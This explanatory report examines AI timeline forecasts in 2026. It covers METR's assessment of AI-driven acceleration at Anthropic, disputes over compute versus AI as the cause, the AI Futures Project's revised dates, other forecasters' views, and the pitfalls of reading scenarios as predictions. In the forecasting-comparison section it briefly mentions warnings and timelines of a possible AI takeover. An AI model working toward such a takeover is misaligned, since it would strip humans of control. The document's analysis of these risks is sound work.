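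The agreement between the six methods is less reassuring than it looks, because the table contains far fewer than six independent pieces of evidence and nearly all of it concerns one company. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the filtered runs helped show which of its settings were plausible. The methods based on uplift use reports from Anthropic's staff, and the automation graph also comes from Anthropic. The project's three anchors had agreed in August too, yet the model still missed the acceleration three months later.

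### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments.

Anthropic would have had a good reason to use more. When researchers get through more ideas, each extra chip for testing those ideas becomes more valuable. In the invented company above, doubling the computing power for experiments would halve the staff speed-up needed for an overall pace of 1.7, from 5.8 to 2.9. Tadepalli used a model of Greenblatt's in which

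software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

and found that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress 1.24 times, even if AI helped the staff no more than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concluded that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the model includes this effect.

AI can reasonably be given some of the credit for the past year's extra experiments, because Anthropic would have run fewer of them if its researchers had been slower. But AI's help and extra chips have different implications for 2027. AI's help can keep growing as AI improves, whereas a company can only move chips from other uses to experiments until it runs short of chips to move. After that it has to buy more, and the feedback loop runs into the limits on money, chips and electricity that could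 make 2030 too early. Figures for Anthropic's experimental compute could largely settle this, but they aren't public.

#### What staff say about their own speed

The other dispute is about self-reports. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported with emoji reactions how much the latest AI sped up their own work, and by October 2026 the reported figure had reached 12 times. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Cotra noted that their results were surprisingly close to the tenfold speed-up she had calculated.

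Tadepalli thinks even a sevenfold speed-up is implausible, because it implies that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. The 98% figure assumes that one person working seven times as fast is worth about fifty people working at normal speed.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12 times.

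This survey is a useful check because people tend to think harder when asked about a trade than when asked to estimate a multiplier. But it compared the best AI with GPT-5.2, which was already helpful, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was contributing. It also concerns another company, which may use AI less effectively. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be slightly higher than the survey implies.

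Doubts about Anthropic's surveys predate the polls. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that previous METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, proposed that a third party question employees and managers instead. METR's interviews partly did this, but METR could publish little of what it found most useful.

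If help from AI were giving Anthropic an overwhelming advantage, other companies should be falling behind. Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks, even though its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic. This evidence is indirect because the companies haven't released their strongest AIs, and Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind is probably still behind on those.

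### Would the loop keep going?

Davidson took METR's assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence.

Davidson's view changed most on the first stage of the loop, because a moderate rise in AI capability seemed to have produced a large rise in research work. On the second stage, Davidson argued that progress had doubled without a shortage of computing power for experiments. Some economists expect faster research to achieve very little unless computing power also grows faster, and Davidson thought the evidence had ruled out the strongest versions of that view. But that conclusion assumes that only labour had accelerated. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also scaled up its experiments, the past year hasn't tested the economists' view.

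Even on Davidson's reading, a shortage of computing power could slow the loop later. Some better methods may also work only at larger scales, so researchers couldn't discover or use them without bigger training runs. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details behind that finding, and a full intelligence explosion might take longer than a year.

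Research that is hard to check could also limit the loop. METR's figures cover benchmarks with well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's AIs are nearing the top of many of them. If AI's judgment about which questions to pursue improves more slowly than its benchmark scores, people will still have to make the most important decisions. METR considers the link between its benchmark results and broader ability uncertain.

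An AI that can replace AI researchers also isn't necessarily better than experts in every other field. Tadepalli argues that getting from a SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) may depend on data from outside AI research, and that METR's assessment provides no evidence about this step. A SAR might design an excellent training method for tax law and still need records of how thousands of disputes turned out. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to overcome such gaps quickly. But the AI Futures Project doesn't treat the step as automatic, since it is less sure of TED-AI before 2028 than of a SAR in 2027.

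This objection is much stronger against TED-AI arriving in 2027 than against it arriving by 2030. If a SAR arrived at the end of 2027 and collecting the missing data took two more years, TED-AI would still arrive by the end of 2029.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. But if nobody slows development down, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

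2030 could be too late even if the loop turns out to be weak. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerates after that. If full automation came at the start of 2029, the two years to the end of 2030 would contain four to six years of progress at the earlier pace.

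## How have the forecasts been revised, and what do the revisions show?

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025 and to much earlier dates during 2026. Each row below follows one milestone, and the dates are medians except in the first row.

| Forecaster | Milestone | April 2025 | Dec 2025 – Jan 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
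| *AI 2027* team | AGI, most likely year | 2027 | | | | |
| Kokotajlo | AC | | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | |
| Lifland | AC | | early to mid-2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | |
| Halstead | AC | | | | January 2029 | |
| Kokotajlo | SAR | | | | end of 2028 | likely in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 2028 | December 2030 | about mid-2029 | | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Lifland | TED-AI | 2031 | January 2035 | about mid-2033 | | 35–65% before 2028 |

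The 35–65% is the range across all six authors of the November forecast.

Several newspapers misreported the change in 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the most likely year in the April 2025 forecast, 2027, with the new model's median of December 2030, which made the delay look like almost four years. They also presented results from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median had started at 2028 and moved by about two and a half years, while Lifland's moved by three and a half.

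### Why the dates moved

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had persuaded him to allow more time between AI beating benchmarks and AI doing the real job. In August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, he moved it to the end of 2029. By November he said "around 2030", because events were running somewhat slower than the scenario.

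Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the *AI 2027* model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced developers. Early results from the new AI Futures Model then led him to move it to 2035.

The forecast dates moved later mostly because the modelling improved. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. So people who took the later dates as a sign that AI was slowing down were mostly mistaken.

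The forecasts changed in April 2026 mostly because of new evidence. METR's new task set and results from newer AIs led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder (AC) would need. Kokotajlo and colleagues also cited the commercial success of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research sooner than the project did.

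The August changes were smaller, about eight months for Kokotajlo's AC date and six for Lifland's. Kokotajlo could now estimate the AC date from coding uplift and revenue as well as the time horizon, and all three methods gave nearly the same date. His colleagues were more cautious. Halstead's model runs gave the AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030, but he thought that was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland added time for unknown mistakes, as he had in April 2025, when he forecast a superhuman coder in 2030 although the model's date was December 2028.

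Part of the August shift may come from a change in what the forecasts meant. Lifland and colleagues decided that their dates would from then on assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The project's documents had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for possible government intervention, but some forecasters were explicitly excluding it. Any forecaster who had allowed for a slowdown would get an earlier date just by removing that allowance.

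METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the November revision. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought a SAR was likely to arrive during 2027. Lifland's forecast changed more over the year. In January his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) was 2035, and by November he gave it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028.

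### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked the project's dates without relying on its models. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they compared the scenario's specific predictions for 2025 with what happened. They gave each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, which is 1 if the quantity moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, and they settled on roughly 65%.

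The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Treating each prediction separately, instead of grouping them first, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was a worse indicator.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve on the graph the team originally shared.

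AI's uplift to software research was well behind the forecast because the team had overestimated how much AI was already helping when it published *AI 2027*. METR's trial with experienced developers had not yet come out. By the end of 2025, the team's estimate of uplift was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Uplift had grown in the meantime, and the AI Futures Project said in a reply to a reader that the grade was arguably too harsh.

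Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 were accurate. AI agents that could book a trip or order food appeared on schedule and, as predicted, few people used them. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In the scenario, China's government has merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a national priority by then, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this in August.

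#### From a pace to a delay

To turn a pace into a date, divide the scenario's waiting time by the pace:

months from April 2025 = months in the scenario ÷ pace

In the scenario, coding automation arrives 21 months after publication and superintelligence about 32 months after. At 65% of that pace, they would arrive after 32 and 49 months.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
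| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 50% | October 2028 | August 2030 |

Later milestones are delayed more. At a 65% pace, coding automation comes 11 months late and superintelligence 17 months late. By this simple calculation, superintelligence arrives in 2030 only if the pace is between about 46% and 56%, which is slower than either of the project's gradings.

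Lifland and Kokotajlo, though, expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. When they adjusted the 65% pace for this, they got mid-2028 for coding automation and mid-2030 for superintelligence. So in February 2026, the grading was a reasonable argument for 2030.

By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The rise may be partly because the August version no longer graded some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow.

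A single multiplier also can't describe progress that is behind the scenario in some ways and ahead in others. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Most of the scenario's progress in 2027 comes from that speed-up. If the estimate is right, dividing by 75% gives dates that are too late.

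### What other forecasters expected

Older forecasts predicted much later dates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report gave a median of 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. It estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and allowed for improving algorithms. Tom Davidson's later model estimated the computing requirement in the same way, added the effect of AI automating research, and gave 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with more recent data. Computing power and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson expected, which means much of the error was in the inputs.

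Surveys of researchers have moved in the same direction. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. The Decoder reports that the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. The two wordings produced a 69-year gap, about five times as large as that change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

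In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events) when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. That level of skill is within the human range.

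The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it did, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Someone with exactly those beliefs would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 and lower by 2030, and would not reach even odds until about 2057.

These experts' forecasts of the time horizon are a reason to doubt the late date. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implied a doubling about every 20 months when METR was finding one about every four. From three hours, even the old seven-month doubling time would reach eight hours in early 2027.

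An expert could be wrong about all that and still be right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect both fast benchmark progress and a late date for human-level AI, because they think benchmarks are weak evidence about it. But Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 also tended to predict slower benchmark progress. Those whose late dates depended on slow progress now have a reason to revise them.

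Individual forecasters and smaller groups gave much earlier dates in late 2026. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had changed its forecast. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) covered the views of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) covered the views of Legg, his co-founder.

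| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus and Manifold, combined | December 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | within two to three years |
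| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | about 2028, previously 2031 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |

The individual forecasters in this table are each dating a slightly different event. An AI might count as Legg's "Minimal AGI" two years before it matches the best experts in every field, so Legg and Patel could give different dates and still agree completely about what will happen. The market figure predates the developments of 2026, so it is weak evidence of what traders would pay now.

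Mowshowitz distinguishes several other dates that people call "timelines", including the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome, and a visible AI takeover. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, warned in November that a takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months. That warning isn't a median forecast for TED-AI. The AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians also mixes milestones, with a 2020 forecast for the point of no return and a 2023 forecast for when AI could do 99% of remote jobs.

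#### Who has been right so far?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did so to a lesser extent. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done quite well.

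The biggest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

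Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, though it underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. In the scenario, that company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. If coding automation arrives in 2027, the scenario will have been more accurate than Lifland's own median forecast of 2030 for a superhuman coder.

Scores like these can change quickly. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 and found that people had been too optimistic about some benchmarks. For example, they had predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. Epoch AI's reviewer didn't think forecasters as a whole should change their views much because of this, and by October 2026 it was clear that doing so would have been a mistake.

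### How to judge a revision

A good forecaster revises when new evidence comes in, so a changed date is a sign of trouble only if the forecaster could have predicted the change.

Suppose a forecaster thinks we are equally likely to be in a fast world, where the chance of human-range AI by 2030 is 80%, or a slow one, where it's 20%. Her forecast is 50%. Next month's test results have a 70% chance of being strong in the fast world and a 30% chance in the slow one. If they are strong, she should think the fast world 70% likely, and her forecast rises to 62%; if they are weak, it falls to 38%. She thinks strong and weak results equally likely, so the average of her possible future forecasts is 50%, the same as her current one. If she thought strong results more likely than weak ones, she would also have to think the fast world more likely, and her forecast should already be above 50%.

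Kokotajlo came close to breaking this rule in December 2025. He wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and expected his next update to move that way, but he left his median unchanged. In that next update, he moved his AC date about a year and a half earlier. If he trusted the information, he should have made part of that change in December.

The rule applies to the average revision, so the direction of the next one can still be predictable. Suppose there's a 5% chance each month of a breakthrough that would raise a 50% forecast to 88%. Otherwise, the forecast should fall to 48%, because another month has passed without a breakthrough. The average is still 50%, but 19 revisions in 20 will be small moves towards a later date. Someone who counted only the directions of the revisions would wrongly conclude that this forecaster was slow to learn.

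A long run of large moves in one direction is more suspicious. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in 16. The total shift of 29 years is stronger evidence that his first forecast was too late and that he updated too slowly. His own account fits this. He said that he was discounting short timelines in 2021 because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them, and he said in 2022 that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks.

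The project's three moves towards earlier dates in 2026 don't show much by themselves, because three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four. Mowshowitz still thinks many forecasters who revised their dates in November were "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal speed for months. That seems a fair criticism of anyone who moved by many years after one report, but less fair of the AI Futures Project, which had already moved in April and August. METR had also seen internal data that outsiders hadn't, and companies have reasons to exaggerate, so it made sense to give METR's account more weight than theirs.

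Forecasters can also overreact. Wiblin (2026) describes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* how the mood turned against AI in 2025 and then reversed within about two months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. By December he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. GPT-5, which many people took as evidence of a slowdown, had been on the existing capabilities trend. Anyone who moved their date later because of GPT-5 and earlier because of Claude Opus 4.5 was probably reacting more to surprise at two products than to any change in the trend.

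Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and then returned to nearly where it started. His median for TED-AI was 2028 in April 2025, then almost 2031, and he now puts the probability that it arrives before 2028 somewhere between 35% and 65%. The move to a later date may still have been right, since the 2025 model had errors that made it predict progress that was too fast. Given these revisions, the project's latest date is about as likely to move by two or three years as the earlier ones were.

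### How many independent opinions are there?

Forecasters who revise their forecasts in the same month may be responding to the same evidence, so their revisions are not necessarily separate pieces of evidence. Suppose ten people read the same report and each raises their forecast from 40% to 60%. Someone who has already read the report has little reason to revise again because those ten did. Their agreement shows that they interpret the report in a similar way, but if the report is wrong, all ten revisions are wrong too.

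Many forecasters who revised their dates in November 2026 were responding to METR's assessment of Anthropic. They also influence one another. Lifland's arguments helped move Kokotajlo in February 2025, as did a conversation with Greenblatt that August. In August 2026, Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months for coding uplift, longer than the surveys suggested, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Lifland moved his date from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, which he attributes at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Deferring to well-informed colleagues can improve each forecast, but it leaves fewer independent opinions to compare.

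Patel's change is somewhat more independent, since AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much larger and its members disagree more, so it's a useful check on a small group of people who talk to each other. However, its latest AGI forecasts predate METR's assessment and most of the year's mathematical results.

Legg's forecast is the most independent because it's older than the evidence everyone else is using. According to the AI Futures Project, he has since 2001 given even odds of human-level AI by 2028, based on trends in computing power and estimates of how much computing the brain does. Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in 1999 and got 2029. Hans Moravec had used it in 1988 and got 2010, which he later changed to 2040. People remember Legg's and Kurzweil's forecasts partly because their dates still look plausible.

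## How does a recommendation differ from a forecast in a scenario document?

Readers can check Legg's and Kurzweil's forecasts once 2028 and 2029 have passed. But some documents put advanced AI in a particular year without forecasting that it will arrive then. The year is chosen to help show a government what it should be ready for, or to help argue for a policy.

Many of these documents are scenarios, which are accounts of how events might unfold over several years. What counts against a scenario depends on what its author was asking:

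| Kind of scenario | The author's question | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | Events turn out differently from what the author thought likely |
| Exploratory | What could happen? | The events described couldn't happen, or the set leaves out an important possibility |
| Prescriptive | What should happen, and what would follow? | The action wouldn't have the effects described, or a different action would be better |

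A document can contain more than one kind, so readers have to check individual claims as well as the label on the cover.

### A forecast: *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* "is not a recommendation or exhortation". They wrote the scenario in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until the ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

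The team made the scenario's predictions specific so that people could later work out who had been right, and this allowed the team to grade the predictions for 2025. A vaguer scenario would have been harder to fault, but the team would have learned less from it.

The second ending is less of a prediction than the first. After finishing the first, the authors added another branch from roughly the same premises to also show a more hopeful outcome. They weren't recommending it, but asking how events could end well is closer to exploration than prediction.

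### Possible futures: the British and OECD scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five futures to test their policies against. They fall into three groups, according to how capable AI is by 2030:

| AI's ability in 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Adoption is limited, and job losses are confined to certain sectors |
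| Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Open Frontier | Adoption is wide, many people lose jobs, and security measures struggle |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | The economy booms, and people stay involved in most tasks |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Transformation Economy | Job losses are widespread, and most of the profits go abroad |
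| Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Growth is substantial, but developers neglect safety and AIs pose severe risks |

Take-Off has Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and the two scenarios above it have AI at roughly the bottom of the human range. Three of the five scenarios therefore include human-range AI or better by 2030, but that doesn't make the chance 60%, because the Government Office for Science didn't estimate likelihoods. Counting scenarios can't replace an estimate because of how the office chose the original set in 2023. It began with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. A very likely future could lose that vote because it resembled one already on the list.

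The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, was even more explicit about this in its AI scenarios. It started with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations, and cut them to about ten types of future. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it considered those futures unlikely.

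Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do a range of tasks that take people hours. If it slows, AI can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, AI can do many professional computer tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Hobbs and colleagues thought the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four paths, and they assigned no probabilities.

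The paper used information up to October 2025. By November 2026, METR's longest time horizon was 27 hours, which is more than three working days. On that narrow measure, AI has already reached the level the "slows" path gives for 2030. Exploratory scenarios can therefore go out of date even though they contain no forecasts, because calling a future plausible is still a claim about the world.

Officials can learn a lot from a set of scenarios without knowing how likely each one is. Suppose a department plans to retrain office workers for other office jobs. The plan might work in Slow Burn, where only some sectors lose jobs, and fail in Transformation Economy, where AI does most of the work without people. The plan has that weakness whichever future is more likely. But how much to spend on fixing it depends on the odds, and if the document doesn't give them, officials will have to estimate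 them.

The British document also contains some ordinary forecasts. One of the Government Office for Science's key findings is that AIs will "likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030. The document's statement that its scenarios aren't predictions applies to the five stories, so readers should judge this finding like any other forecast.

### A plan: *Net Zero by 2050*

The International Energy Agency's *Net Zero by 2050*, published in 2021, starts from a goal and works out what the energy sector would have to do to reach it. On its path, sales of new petrol and diesel cars end by 2035. If people are still buying petrol cars in 2036, that will show that the world didn't follow the path, not that the agency made a bad forecast.

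The plan could still be wrong if its steps would not bring emissions down to zero, or if another route would get there at lower cost. Someone could also accept all the agency's calculations but reject the goal. The calculations are conditional predictions, so evidence can count against them even if no government adopts the plan. For example, if a country phased out petrol cars and its emissions fell much less than expected, that would be a reason to doubt that the path would work for other countries.

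The AI Futures Project links to the agency's report as a precedent for *AI 2040: Plan A*, which also recommends an action and predicts its effects.

A plan also needs descriptive claims about its starting point and about what would happen without the plan. These claims can be false even if the recommendation is sensible.

### Why details make a story more convincing

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

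An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because the combination is one of the ways a suspension could happen. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the two together, more than three times the 0.14% for the suspension alone.

The invasion gives people a reason for the suspension that they would otherwise have to think of themselves. The effect was smaller when the reason was obvious. People gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption an average probability of 0.22%, which increased to 0.36% when the scenario also included a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

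Psychologists have disputed how much of this is a mistake. Hertwig (1999) argued that sound reasoning involves more than following the rule that two events together are never more probable than either alone. People might, for instance, read the longer question as asking how likely a suspension would be *if* Russia invaded, in which case a higher probability would be reasonable.

Tversky and Kahneman had tested whether students who broke the conjunction rule were answering the conditional question instead. Those students estimated on average that 45% of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A new group, asked what share of men over 55 had had one, said 59%, so the first group wasn't simply answering the conditional question. That doesn't prove the same of the forecasters in Istanbul. But a reader who did confuse the two questions would still be misled by a scenario, because they would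 mistake the chance of the ending given the story for the overall chance of the ending.

When the health question was asked in its original wording, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The share fell to 31% when students first had to estimate how many men were over 55, and to 25% when they had to say how many men out of 100 fitted each description. Readers of a scenario can use both changes by estimating each important step separately, then asking in how many of 100 possible futures all the steps would happen.

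#### Ten likely steps

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

By the seventh step, the chance that everything has gone as described is below half. To be 90% confident in the whole story, a forecaster would need to be about 99% confident in each step.

Specifying a year lowers the story's chance further. The invented forecaster in the first section of this report gave her most likely year, 2028, a 16% chance. If the story also has to happen in that year, and each of the other steps still has a 90% chance, the whole story has about a 6% chance.

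But a scenario's outcome can be likely even when its exact sequence of events is not. In the other 65% of cases, at least one step fails, but events might still lead to the same outcome. If they do in half of those cases, the outcome has a 67% chance overall. It would also be a mistake to dismiss *AI 2027* because its exact sequence is improbable, since superintelligence could arrive by many other routes.

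A ten-step plan with the same 35% chance of working may well be the right choice if the best alternative has a 10% chance, even though the plan will probably fail. The danger is that its supporters will think it will probably succeed. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios encourage this mistake, because success is a single chain of likely steps, which is easy to tell as a story, while failure can come from many separate and individually unlikely accidents.

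### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate scientists have argued for years about RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse-gas emissions that was published in 2011 and that many people read as a forecast. The 8.5 is the resulting change in the Earth's energy balance by 2100, in watts per square metre. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that its developers assumed no climate policy and meant it to be near the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. The best estimate of the resulting warming was 4.3°C by the end of the century.

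Some researchers then called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which wrongly implied that it was the most likely world without climate policy rather than one possible version. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame this confusion on poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. In reply, Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, criticised the commentary, noting that people usually cited a range of 3–5°C for business as usual, whereas Hausfather had argued for about 3°C. Schmidt (2020), also replying, in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought that doing so was "not very substantive".

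Schwalm and colleagues (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the scenario itself. Total emissions up to then were within 1% of its path, and they considered it the best match to current and stated policies until mid-century. That is a reasonable case for using RCP8.5 to study physical risks over the next few decades, but weaker support for the scenario's later years, because a running total is slow to reflect a levelling off in annual emissions. According to McSweeney and colleagues, annual emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5, a much lower path.

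In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (April 2026), Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues left such high emissions out of the next set of climate scenarios because they judged that cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions had made them implausible. They define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", admit that this judgment is subjective, and give no probabilities.

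A month later, President Trump announced that the United Nations had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He was treating a worst case as a failed forecast. The researchers who had called RCP8.5 business as usual also mistook a worst case for a forecast, though they drew the opposite conclusion.

It is still unclear whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible. Chris Smith, one of the researchers behind the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was plausible in 2010 and that the world has since ruled it out by changing course. Critics argued in 2017 that its fivefold increase in coal use was exceptionally unlikely. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened without climate policies. A scenario meant as a warning is hard to judge for the same reason, since people may heed it and avoid the outcome.

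The misreading also distorts estimates of what policy has achieved. Hausfather and colleagues compare the new medium scenario, with 2.8°C of warming by 2100, with the average older no-policy scenario, with about 3.5°C. The difference suggests that policy and technology have prevented about 0.7°C of warming. Using RCP8.5 as the comparison would raise that estimate to 1.7°C.

The British AI scenarios could be misread in the same way. All five leave out any intervention by the British government, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. A newspaper might describe Take-Off as what will happen if Britain does nothing, but the government doesn't intervene in Slow Burn either.

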